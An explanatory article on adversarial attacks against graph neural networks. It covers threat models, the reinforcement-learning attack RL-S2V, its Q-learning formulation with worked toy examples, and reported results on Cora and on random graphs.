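# Reinforcement-learning attacks on graph neural networks: RL-S2V, NIPA and single-node injection under tight budgets

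## Graph neural networks and what an attacker can see and change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes (such as papers, bank accounts or atoms) with edges joining some pairs of them. It computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, then uses these representations to classify single nodes or the whole graph. Every prediction therefore depends on a node's surroundings, and someone who can change the surroundings can sometimes change the prediction. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes a classifier, called the victim model, give wrong answers. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li et al., 2018) gives the example of a criminal who tries to improve a credit prediction by connecting with other people on Facebook or LinkedIn,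 which costs almost nothing.

The same paper introduced RL-S2V, an attack that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to find which edges to add or delete. Later researchers trained similar programs to plant fake nodes in a training graph, and then to attach one fake node to one chosen target. Most other attacks follow the gradient of a classifier's error, the direction in which the error grows fastest. The main argument for reinforcement learning is that it can work when the attacker has no access to this gradient, so its value depends heavily on what the attacker can see.

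### From a citation graph to a prediction

Most experiments in this field use a few citation graphs, most often Cora. Its nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers and its 5,429 edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 binary features, which mark the words from a fixed vocabulary that occur in it, and belongs to one of seven topics, such as neural networks or theory. The graph can be written as an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $u$ and column $v$ if an edge joins papers $u$ and $v$, and a feature matrix $X$, which has one row of word indicators per paper.

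In node classification, the network is usually trained on the topics of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and has to predict the topics of the others. The unlabelled papers and their citations are already in the graph during training. This is called transductive learning. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph, such as a drug molecule labelled with its function. The network pools the node representations into one, for instance by adding them up, and classifies the result.

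Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the victim model in most of the attacks on node classification. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

The innermost product, $XW^{(0)}$, compresses each paper's 1,433 indicators into a short list of numbers (16 in the Cora experiments). Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A second round with $W^{(1)}$ and $\hat{A}$ produces seven numbers per paper, which the softmax turns into probabilities. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to make the network's predictions for the labelled papers match their labels.

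The matrix $\hat{A}$ holds the mixing weights. Neighbour $j$ enters the sum for node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one for a connection to itself. In a toy graph of five papers with edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 and 4–5, paper 1 has $d=3$ and paper 2 has $d=2$, so paper 2 enters paper 1's sum with weight $1/\sqrt{6}\approx 0.41$. Paper 3, with $d=3$, enters with weight 0.33. A neighbour with many citations would get a much smaller weight. Two rounds of mixing reach two steps out, so the prediction for paper 1 depends on the words of paper 4 but not on those of paper 5.

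On Cora, Kipf and Welling's GCN, which mixes information across citations, classified 81.5% of test papers correctly, against 55.1% for a network that used only the papers' words. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, point out that this mixing also lets an attacker change the prediction for a node without touching the node's own features or edges.

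### When the attack happens and what it aims at

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while the victim model stays fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so that the victim model learns from corrupted data. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, put both into one formula. The attacker looks for a changed graph $\hat{G}$ that solves

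$$\min_{\hat{G}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$ and the attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ falls as the classifier's mistakes grow. Setting $G'$ to the clean graph gives evasion, and setting $G'=\hat{G}$ gives poisoning. Poisoning is harder to compute, because every candidate change alters the weights that training would arrive at, and the attacker has to anticipate that.

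Whether evasion or poisoning is more realistic depends on when the victim model's owner retrains it. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced the Nettack attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They argue that pure evasion is unrealistic for graphs like Cora because the test nodes are present in training, so the owner would retrain on the manipulated graph anyway. That seems right for a citation graph that someone classifies once, but it is less convincing for a fraud detector that runs for weeks between retrainings.

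An attack can aim at one node, such as the attacker's own account, or at the classifier's overall accuracy. Authors often call these attacks "targeted" and "untargeted", but not everyone uses the terms this way. Jin and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack on a chosen set of nodes. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, use it for an attack that forces one particular wrong label. Dai and colleagues follow that second usage and call their attacks non-targeted, although each of their attacks on Cora aims at a single paper.

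Attacks on one node also divide into direct attacks, in which the attacker alters the target's own edges or features, and influencer attacks, in which the attacker controls only other nodes and affects the target through them.

### What the attacker can see

Dai and colleagues ranked four levels of access by how much the attacker learns about the victim model.

| Access | Name in the RL-S2V paper | What the attacker gets from the victim model |
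|---|---|---|
| White-box | WBA | Everything, including gradients |
| Scores | PBA-C | Class probabilities for any graph the attacker submits |
| Labels only | PBA-D | The predicted class for any graph the attacker submits |
| Restricted | RBA | Answers to queries on some instances, and none on the instances to attack |

PBA stands for practical black-box attack. In PBA-C the attacker sees confidence scores, and in PBA-D only discrete labels. This difference matters because an attacker with scores can try a change, see the probability of the correct class fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and keep going in that direction, while an attacker with only labels sees no difference until the prediction changes. Restricted access rules out testing candidate changes on the target itself, but the attacker can still use a policy, a rule for choosing changes, trained on other nodes.

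An attacker can also avoid queries entirely by training a surrogate model, a stand-in classifier, on whatever data are available. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find a change that fools it, and hopes the same change fools the victim. Nettack's surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU, which simplifies the formula to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. Zügner and Günnemann attack overall accuracy with nearly the same surrogate and assume no knowledge of the victim's weights, outputs or architecture. The attacker still needs to know the data, and in their main experiments has the whole graph, all features and the training labels. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) argues that this is plausible in a citation network, where links, texts and research topics are public but the victim model is not.

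An attacker can also combine the two routes. *Dagger* (2026) describes how to build a surrogate from label-only queries, with a query budget of 5% of the victim's training graph, and lists attacks through the surrogate as one of its uses.

Researchers call nearly all of these attacks "black-box", but they draw the boundaries differently. Jin and colleagues class a surrogate attack as gray-box because the attacker has the training labels, while *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classes gradient attacks through a surrogate as "transfer-based black-box". Xu and colleagues reserve gray-box for an attacker who trains a generator of adversarial examples with full access to the victim and then no longer needs it. Tables that classify the methods can also be unreliable. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of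 Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists RL-S2V as both an evasion and a poisoning attack, but Dai and colleagues attacked only classifiers that were already trained. For any given result, it is safer to check whether the attacker used scores, labels or a surrogate.

Even the label-only setting may assume more access than an attacker has. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) considers an intruder who controls a few compromised machines, cannot see any of the detector's predictions, and can change the graph only through real traffic, for example by contacting outside devices that then appear as new nodes.

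### What the attacker can change

The budget is the limit on changes, usually written $\Delta$. For edits to existing nodes and edges, Zügner and colleagues count every flipped entry in either table:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta,$$

where the primes mark the changed graph. One added citation costs one unit, and so does one added word. They doubt that a count is enough to keep an attack unnoticed, so they also require that the distribution of node degrees stay nearly the same and that any added word already occur alongside the paper's other words elsewhere in the data. Dai and colleagues cap the number of edited edges and allow edits only between nodes within a few steps of each other, on the reasoning that a new friendship between people with no friends in common looks suspicious.

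Node injection has a different kind of budget, which limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges each can have, and sometimes the number of features each can have. It is practical because anyone can open a new account, whereas editing an edge between two existing accounts requires some control over them. When the attacker injects a single node with one edge, almost the only choices left are the node's features and its neighbour.

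In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks under uniform conditions, over 453,000 experiments in all. They allowed one change per target and deliberately included well-connected nodes, which resist attack better. The usual measure is the misclassification rate, the share of target nodes with a wrong prediction after the attack. It can include nodes that the victim got wrong beforehand, but Ngo and colleagues picked only targets that the victim had classified correctly. With a GCN on Cora, Nettack reached 29.6% in evasion and 33.5% in poisoning. PR-BCD, a gradient method for large graphs, reached 32.1% and 32.8%. A naive attack that picks edges from node degrees and features, without a gradient or surrogate, reached 13.2% and 15.5%. So the two stronger attacks fool the GCN on roughly a third of these targets with a single edit, and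 the naive attack fools it on a little under half as many.

These numbers also show that gradients work on graphs, though less naturally than on images. An attacker can make every pixel of an image slightly darker, and the gradient precisely describes the effect of such tiny steps. An edge, however, is either present or absent. The gradient for the pair $(u,v)$ estimates the effect of adding a small fraction of an edge, but the attacker has to add the whole edge, which also changes the degrees of both nodes and therefore the weights of all their other neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann handle this by treating the entries of $A$ as continuous while they compute gradients, then flipping the single pair with the most promising gradient, recomputing, and repeating. The problem is milder for features. In Nettack's linear surrogate, each word contributes separately to the score gap between two given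 classes, so the gradient gives the exact effect of flipping a word.

Exhaustive search is the alternative, but it quickly becomes impractical. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are 3.7 million ways to flip one edge and about 6.7 trillion ways to flip two. In general, the count grows like $N^{2\Delta}$ for $\Delta$ flips in a graph of $N$ nodes. An attacker who can flip only one edge and knows the target can restrict the search to the 2,707 pairs that include it, and can try them all if the victim model answers that many queries.

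### Learning an attack by trial and error

We can use the same five papers to show what a reinforcement learner does. Papers 1 and 2 get the value +1, for theory vocabulary, and papers 3, 4 and 5 get −1, for neural-network vocabulary. In place of the GCN, we use a cruder classifier that adds up the values of a paper and its neighbours and predicts "theory" if the total is zero or more. Paper 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, so its total is $1+1-1=1$ and the classifier predicts "theory". The attacker wants to change this prediction and may flip two of the ten pairs of papers, adding the edge if it is missing and deleting it if it exists.

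Three flips lower the total, each by one: deleting 1–2, adding 1–4 and adding 1–5. None of them changes the answer alone, but any two together do, so 3 of the 45 possible pairs of flips succeed. With score access, the attacker needs no learning. It tries all ten first flips, keeps one that lowers the score most, then tries the remaining nine, which takes at most 19 queries. With label-only access, the attacker can't tell which first flips help, because none of them changes the label.

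A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to describe such a sequence of choices. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, define it by states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. In the toy example, the state is the current graph and the target, an action flips a pair not yet used, and the transition applies the flip. The reward is 0 after the first flip and, after the second, +1 if the answer has changed and −1 if it hasn't. The horizon, the number of actions before the episode ends, is two. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the learner seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward.

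**Q-learning** estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\,Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows and $a'$ runs over the actions available there. Take $\gamma=1$. Adding 1–4 earns nothing at once, but the best next flip earns +1, so its value is +1. Adding 2–5 also earns nothing at once, and no second flip can then rescue the attack, so its value is −1. Once the learner has these values, the policy is simply to take the action with the largest one.

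The learner finds these values by starting from a guess and, after each action, moving $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Suppose all values start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the first episode adds 1–4 and then 1–5. The second flip's value rises to 0.5, but the first flip's value stays at zero because all later values were still zero when it was updated. It rises to 0.25 the next time the learner begins with 1–4. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this slow backward spread of a late reward as a drawback of one-step updates, and they speed it up by using sums over several steps. A table could not hold a value for every state and action on a graph the size of Cora, so a neural network estimates $Q$ from the graph.

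**Actor-critic** methods train the policy directly. One network, the actor, gives the action probabilities. Another, the critic, estimates $V(s)$, the total reward to expect from state $s$ under the current policy. The actor then raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate, and the size of the adjustment follows the advantage,

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

which the learner can estimate after one step as $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. In the toy, an untrained actor that flips pairs at random succeeds once in 15 episodes, so $V$ at the start is $\tfrac{1}{15}-\tfrac{14}{15}\approx-0.87$. After adding 1–4, two of the nine remaining flips succeed and $V$ rises to −0.56. The advantage of adding 1–4 is therefore +0.31. A wasted first flip has advantage −0.13. The actor learns to favour 1–4 even though seven in nine of the random episodes that begin with it end in failure.

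Mnih and colleagues ran many such learners in parallel, each updating shared networks without waiting for the others, and called the method A3C. In A2C (advantage actor-critic), the learners update together.

Large updates can wreck a policy, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used guard against that. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data, and maximise the average over the collected actions of

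$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. The random actor above adds 1–4 as its first flip with probability 0.10. Since the advantage is positive, the objective rewards an increase up to 0.12 and nothing beyond, until the actor has collected fresh episodes. The clipping matters in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the same method without clipping averaged −0.39.

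All of this machinery exists to pass credit back from a late reward to early actions. If the attacker in the toy example can make only one flip instead of two, there are no early actions. The maximum in the Bellman equation drops out, $Q^*(s,a)$ is just the reward for $a$, and an attacker who can query the victim might as well try each of the ten flips. Learning can still help at a horizon of one if what the attacker learns on some nodes carries over to others, which saves queries or lets the attack work with restricted access. It can also help if the single change consists of several smaller choices, as when the attacker picks an injected node's features word by word.

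## RL-S2V learns to edit edges from predicted labels (2018)

RL-S2V is an evasion attack. It adds or deletes a small, fixed number of edges in a graph so that a trained classifier mislabels one target, either a node or, in graph classification, the whole graph. The attacker tries edits, observes the predicted label, and gradually learns which edits work. "S2V" stands for structure2vec, the graph neural network that scores the possible edits.

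RL-S2V extends S2V-DQN, which Dai, Khalil and colleagues introduced in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017). S2V-DQN learns to solve problems such as minimum vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. It repeatedly picks the node with the highest learned score and receives a reward after each pick. An attacker has to choose among edges, which far outnumber nodes, and finds out only at the end whether the attack worked. Most of what is new in RL-S2V deals with these two differences.

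### The objective, and keeping the true class the same

Take a target $c$ with true label $y$ in a graph $G$, and a trained victim model $f$. The attacker looks for a modified graph $\tilde G$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde G}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde G,c)\neq y\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G,c)=1.$$

The first expression is 1 if the victim model misclassifies the target and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if the edits leave the target's true class unchanged. Without this condition, an attacker could rewire a paper's citations until the paper actually belonged to another topic, and the classifier's new prediction would be correct.

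Dai and colleagues test the condition in two ways. One uses a gold classifier $f^*$, which always returns the true class, and requires $f^*(G,c)=f^*(\tilde G,c)$. For this they generated 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three connected components and trained the victim to count them. A single traversal of the graph gives the correct count, so it can serve as the gold classifier. The attacker may add an edge within a component but not one that joins two components. A gold classifier is available only for problems that can be solved without a GNN.

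For real data they use a limit on size and distance instead:

$$\mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G,c)=\mathbb{1}\big[\,|(E-\tilde E)\cup(\tilde E-E)|\le m\,\big]\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\tilde E\subseteq\mathcal{N}(G,b)\big].$$

Here $E$ and $\tilde E$ are the edges before and after the attack, so the first factor allows at most $m$ changed edges. (The paper prints "$<m$", but it defines $m$ as the maximum and its attack makes $m$ edits.) The set $\mathcal{N}(G,b)$ contains all pairs of nodes at most $b$ steps apart in the original graph. Existing edges always qualify, so the second factor restricts only additions. The victim's owner can ignore any proposed edit that breaks either rule.

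This limit only weakly guarantees that an edit preserves a node's true label. Cora has about four edges per paper on average, so two deletions can remove half of a typical paper's neighbourhood. Dai and colleagues warn that deleting two or more edges could change the true label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, using synthetic graphs generated from a model with known probabilities. This let them compute a node's most likely class after any edit, and the optimal classifier, which picks that class, plays the same role as $f^*$. For a majority of nodes, the most likely class had changed in a large fraction of the graphs that the usual edge budgets allowed. Nodes with few edges are the main difficulty, because even a small budget can cut them off from all their original neighbours.

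Gosch and colleagues also count an attack as adversarial only if the victim agreed with the reference classifier before the attack. The RL-S2V objective does not require this, so a target that the victim already misclassifies counts as a success.

### The attack as a decision process

RL-S2V turns each target into its own Markov decision process, which works much like the five-paper toy example.

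- **State:** the partly edited graph together with the target, $s_t=(\hat G_t,c)$. The first state is the clean graph.
- **Action:** a pair of nodes. Darvariu and colleagues describe it as a toggle, which adds an edge between the two nodes if there is none and deletes it if there is one.
- **Reward:** zero until the last edit, then +1 if $f(\tilde G,c)\neq y$ and −1 otherwise.
- **Horizon:** exactly $m$ edits. If fewer are enough, the attacker spends the rest on dummy edges that change nothing.

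The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, since the episodes are short and have a fixed length.

The attacker uses the victim model only to compute the final reward, which depends only on the victim's predicted label. Label-only access is therefore enough, and each episode takes one query, however many edits it contains. DeepRobust, a software library with an adapted version of the original code, runs the victim only after the episode ends, then converts a correct prediction into a reward of −1 and a wrong one into +1. The attacker needs the true label $y$ to compute the reward, but could use the victim's prediction on the clean graph instead.

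With score access, the attacker can replace the ±1 reward with the victim's classification loss on the edited graph, which is $-\log$ of the probability of the correct class. The reward still comes only at the end of the episode, but it now depends on how close a failed attack came to succeeding. An episode that leaves the correct class at 0.55 gets a reward of 0.60, and one that leaves it at 0.95 gets 0.05, whereas both would get −1 under the ±1 reward.

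Raising the loss isn't quite the same goal as causing a misclassification, though. Suppose one attack on a Cora paper lowers the correct topic's probability to 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over the other six topics, at about 0.12 each. The prediction is still correct, and the loss is 1.20. Another attack lowers the correct topic's probability only to 0.45 but raises one other topic's to 0.50. That attack succeeds, yet its loss is only 0.80, so using the loss as the reward would favor the failed attack.

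### Choosing an edge one endpoint at a time

To choose an edit by Q-learning, the attacker has to compare the values of all possible edits. Cora's 2,708 papers form $2{,}708^2$, or about 7.3 million, ordered pairs. Even half as many, counting each edge once, would be too many to score at every step of every episode. S2V-DQN avoided this problem because its actions were single nodes.

RL-S2V therefore chooses the endpoints of each edit one at a time, first $u$, then $v$ given $u$. On Cora this takes $2\times2{,}708=5{,}416$ node scores per edit. Compared with scoring every pair, the reduction is greater on larger graphs. The largest graph in the paper, a day of e-commerce transactions with about 2.4 million nodes, has 5.7 trillion ordered pairs, but each edit takes only 4.8 million node scores.

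Each choice gets its own Q-function:

$$Q^{1*}(s_t,u)=\max_{v}\,Q^{2*}(s_t,u,v),$$
$$Q^{2*}(s_t,u,v)=r\big(s_t,(u,v)\big)+\max_{u'}\,Q^{1*}(s_{t+1},u').$$

$Q^{1*}$ is the value of $u$ as an endpoint if the attacker goes on to choose the best partner for it. $Q^{2*}$ is the value of the finished edit, including everything that can follow. The paper prints $s_t$ in the last term of the second equation, but the edit has already changed the graph by then, so the next state must be meant. The paper's own unrolled version of the equations has it right:

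$$\begin{aligned}
Q^*_{1,1}(s_1,u_1)&=\max_{v_1}Q^*_{1,2}(s_1,u_1,v_1)\\
Q^*_{1,2}(s_1,u_1,v_1)&=\max_{u_2}Q^*_{2,1}(s_2,u_2)\\
&\ \ \vdots\\
Q^*_{m,1}(s_m,u_m)&=\max_{v_m}Q^*_{m,2}(s_m,u_m,v_m)\\
Q^*_{m,2}(s_m,u_m,v_m)&=r(\tilde G,c).
\end{aligned}$$

Only the last line contains a reward, and the others pass the best available value backwards. With the ±1 reward, every exact value is therefore +1 if the attack can still succeed from that point and −1 if it can't.

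If the values are exact, picking the best endpoint and then its best partner gives the best edge. With estimated values, the split leaves more room for error, because $Q^1$ scores an endpoint before the attacker has scored any partners for it. The split also doubles the number of decisions from $m$ to $2m$. Even an attack with a single edit has two steps, and the first has no reward of its own. So when $m=1$, Q-learning still has to pass reward back, but only from the choice of the second endpoint to the choice of the first.

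The toggle can also waste an edit when only additions would help, because the attacker may choose a pair that an edge already joins. RNet-DQN, a later method for adding edges to make networks more robust, also splits each edge into two choices but excludes existing edges. Darvariu and colleagues report that it performs strictly better than RL-S2V as a result.

### One episode with two edits

In the five-paper toy graph from earlier, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 and 4–5, paper 1 starts with a total of 1. The attacker has $m=2$ edits to push that total below zero.

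Under the distance rule with $b=2$, the attacker may delete any of the four edges or add 1–4, 2–3 or 3–5, whose endpoints are two steps apart. Adding 1–5 would help, but the rule forbids it because those papers are three steps apart. It stays forbidden even after the attacker adds 1–4 and brings them closer, because the rule measures distance in the original graph. Of the 21 ways to choose two of the seven allowed edits, only deleting 1–2 and adding 1–4 works.

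The table gives the exact values for each choice. A forbidden edit counts as a wasted move.

| Choice | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1, first endpoint | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| Edit 1, partner for 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | – | −1 | 1 |
| Edit 2, first endpoint | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Edit 2, partner for 2 | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

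In the first row, papers 1, 2 and 4 tie because each is an endpoint of a useful edit. Suppose the attacker picks 4. Its only useful partner is 1, so the attacker adds 1–4. Paper 1's total falls to 0, the label is still "theory", and the attacker makes no query and receives no reward. In the new graph, paper 4 drops to −1 because nothing more can be gained there. The attacker picks 2, then 1, which deletes 1–2 and brings the total to $1-1-1=-1$. The attacker queries the victim once, gets "neural networks", and receives +1.

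At the start of training the attacker has none of these values. If it tries pairs of allowed edits at random, it gets a reward of +1 about once in 21 episodes, and must then propagate that reward back through four choices.

The example also shows how the size limit can fail to keep a paper's correct label unchanged. The attack removed paper 1's only theory neighbour and gave it a second neural-network neighbour. Someone judging the paper by its citations might well agree with the new label.

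### Scoring nodes with structure2vec

A real graph has far too many states for a table of values, so RL-S2V estimates them with neural networks. These networks first compute a vector $\mu_v$, called an embedding, for every node $v$ in the current graph. They use structure2vec, which starts with $\mu_v^{(0)}=0$ and repeats

$$\mu_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_3\,x(v)+W_4\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}\mu_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

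for $K$ rounds, where $x(v)$ holds the node's features and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. Dai and colleagues tried $K$ from 1 to 5.

Suppose both weights are 1 and every paper in the toy graph has the feature 1. After one round, every embedding is 1. After two rounds, each paper's embedding is its number of neighbours plus one, so papers 1 and 3 both have 3. After three rounds, paper 1 has 6 and paper 3 has 7, because paper 3's neighbours have more connections in total.

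Unlike a GCN, structure2vec sums the neighbours' vectors without weighting them by degree, uses the same weights in every round, and feeds in the node's own features again each time. *Discriminative Embeddings of Latent Variable Models for Structured Data* (Dai, Dai and Song, 2016) derives this formula from a statistical model in which every node has a hidden variable that depends on its features and on its neighbours' hidden variables. Exact inference takes a lot of computation when the graph has cycles. A standard approximation, mean-field inference, treats the hidden variables as independent and repeatedly updates each node's distribution from those of its neighbours. Structure2vec replaces each distribution with a vector and each update with a learned function.

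RL-S2V then needs a summary $\mu(s)$ of the whole state. For an attack on a whole graph, this is the sum of all node embeddings. For an attack on a node, it consists of the sum over the nodes within $b$ steps of the target, followed by the target's own embedding. The target's embedding has to be there because the same edit can be useful against one paper and useless against another. The two Q-functions are small networks on top of these vectors:

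$$Q^1(s,u)=w_1^\top\,\sigma\big(M_1^\top[\mu_u,\ \mu(s)]\big),\qquad Q^2(s,u,v)=w_2^\top\,\sigma\big(M_2^\top[\mu_u,\ \mu_v,\ \mu(s)]\big).$$

The square brackets join vectors end to end, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and each formula produces a single number. $Q^1$ and $Q^2$ have separate weights, including those inside structure2vec.

The unrolled equations require $2m$ different functions, one for each choice in the episode. Dai and colleagues found that two, reused for every edit, are typically enough. This can't be exact when $m>1$, because the networks' inputs don't include the number of edits remaining. In the toy graph, the clean graph is worth +1 with two edits left. If the attacker uses one on a dummy edge, the same graph is worth −1, but the networks receive the same input. This problem doesn't arise when $m=1$.

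### One Q-function for every target

Each target defines a separate decision process, and the attacker could train a new Q-function for each. RL-S2V trains one for all of them. With weights $\theta$, it aims at

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tilde G_i,c_i)\big],$$

where $\tilde G_i$ is the graph that results when the attacker always takes the highest-scoring choice against target $i$.

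A shared Q-function is possible because the networks score nodes by their features and surroundings, not by their identity, so the same weights work on any node in a graph of any size. S2V-DQN had already shown that such scores can carry over to larger graphs. After training on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes, it found vertex covers that were on average 0.3% larger than the best known ones on new graphs of that size, and 0.6% larger on graphs of 1,000 to 1,200 nodes.

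Once the policy is trained, an attacker needs only restricted access to attack new targets. During training, the attacker queries the victim about one set of targets. For a new target, the attacker can then compute embeddings and take the best-scoring edits without querying the victim again. On Cora, Dai and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 papers and then attacked 500 others, where it did better than random deletions. The attacker still needs the graph and the node features to compute embeddings, and the victim has to make similar mistakes on similar targets for the policy to transfer.

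Training follows S2V-DQN, and Darvariu and colleagues call RL-S2V a variant of that method. The learner usually picks the highest-scoring node but sometimes picks one at random to discover new edits. S2V-DQN uses experience replay, storing past experience and updating the networks on random batches of it. It also updates from rewards summed over several steps. Nie, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Reinforcement learning on graphs*, describe another common way to stabilise deep Q-learning, computing the training targets with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

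Reusing old experience helps an attacker because every new episode requires a query. The victim is fixed, so old rewards stay valid. Methods that adjust a policy directly, such as actor-critic, generally need fresh episodes after each update, which Dai, Khalil and colleagues gave as a reason to expect Q-learning to need fewer samples. In the RL-S2V paper, however, Dai and colleagues say they chose Q-learning because it was more stable than advantage actor-critic in preliminary experiments. They published no numbers for that comparison, so it's thin evidence about which method suits graph attacks in general.

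### The other attacks in the paper

Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with three simpler attacks, each of which needs different access to the victim.

| Attack | Lowest access that suffices | Cost of proposing one attack |
|---|---|---|
| RandSampling | Restricted | $O(1)$ |
| GradArgmax | White-box | $O(\lvert V\rvert^2)$ |
| GeneticAlg | Scores | $O(\lvert V\rvert+\lvert E\rvert)$ |
| RL-S2V | Restricted, after training with labels | $O(\lvert V\rvert+\lvert E\rvert)$ |

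The computing time for a single proposed attack grows with the number of nodes $|V|$ and edges $|E|$. This excludes the queries and computing time that RL-S2V needs for training.

**RandSampling** adds or deletes random edges and keeps any edit that passes the validity rule. It learns nothing from the victim.

**GradArgmax** computes the victim model's gradient for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. A positive gradient suggests adding the edge and a negative one suggests deleting it. The attack greedily makes the valid edits with the largest gradients until it uses up the budget. Because it considers every pair, the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Dai and colleagues note that it can't scale to large graphs without further approximation. It was also fairly weak against whole-graph classifiers. They suspect this is because the last pooling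 step passes the gradient back to every node, which makes most of its entries similar.

**GeneticAlg** keeps a population of 100 edited graphs and improves it over 10 rounds, which takes on the order of 1,000 evaluations of the victim per target. A candidate's fitness is the victim's loss, and the fittest candidates become parents. A child keeps all edges that its two parents share and a random selection of those that only one parent has. Mutation then moves one end of some edited edges to another node.

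Mixing parents can help, as the toy graph shows. Suppose one parent has deleted edge 1–2 and added 2–3, while the other has added 1–4 and deleted 4–5. Each has one useful edit and one useless one, so paper 1's total is 0 in both and neither attack succeeds. A child can inherit just the two useful edits and change the label. It could also inherit all four and exceed the budget, so the attacker has to check every child.

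With label-only access, the two parents look like any other failed candidate, so selection has no basis for choosing among candidates until one succeeds. RL-S2V has the same problem on any single target, but it has the advantage that a success against one paper also changes the scores it gives to edits around all the others.

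## How RL-S2V fared with one edge to change, and the rewiring attack that followed (2018 to 2021)

Dai and colleagues tested RL-S2V on whole-graph classification and node classification. In each test, the attacker first learned a policy on one set of targets, using the victim's predicted labels as feedback, and then applied it to a second set without querying the victim again.

### Counting the components of random graphs

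The whole-graph test used the 15,000 random graphs described earlier, split equally among those with one, two and three connected components. The victim, a structure2vec classifier, had to count the components, and no edit was allowed to change the true count. Test set I held 1,500 graphs and test set II held 150. Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment for three graph sizes and for victims that combined information from neighbouring nodes over two to five rounds. With four rounds, the victim's accuracy on test set I was as follows.

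| Attack | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.87% | 97.53% | 98.73% |
| RandSampling | 95.13% | 82.80% | 80.93% |
| GradArgmax | 95.80% | 70.53% | 67.80% |
| GeneticAlg | 65.33% | 53.70% | 61.60% |
| RL-S2V | 70.20% | 58.73% | 64.47% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. On the medium-sized graphs, RL-S2V lowered accuracy by 39 points using only predicted labels, while GeneticAlg lowered it by 44 using confidence scores. GeneticAlg did better in all twelve combinations of graph size and number of rounds, by 0.6 to 7 points. So confidence scores helped the attacker, but most of the drop in accuracy was possible without them.

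High accuracy on clean graphs was a poor guide to robustness. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, going from two message-passing rounds to five raised the victim's clean accuracy from 92.60% to 97.93% but lowered its accuracy under RL-S2V from 61.00% to 49.47%. On the smallest graphs, more rounds instead raised accuracy under attack, which reached 91.27% with five rounds.

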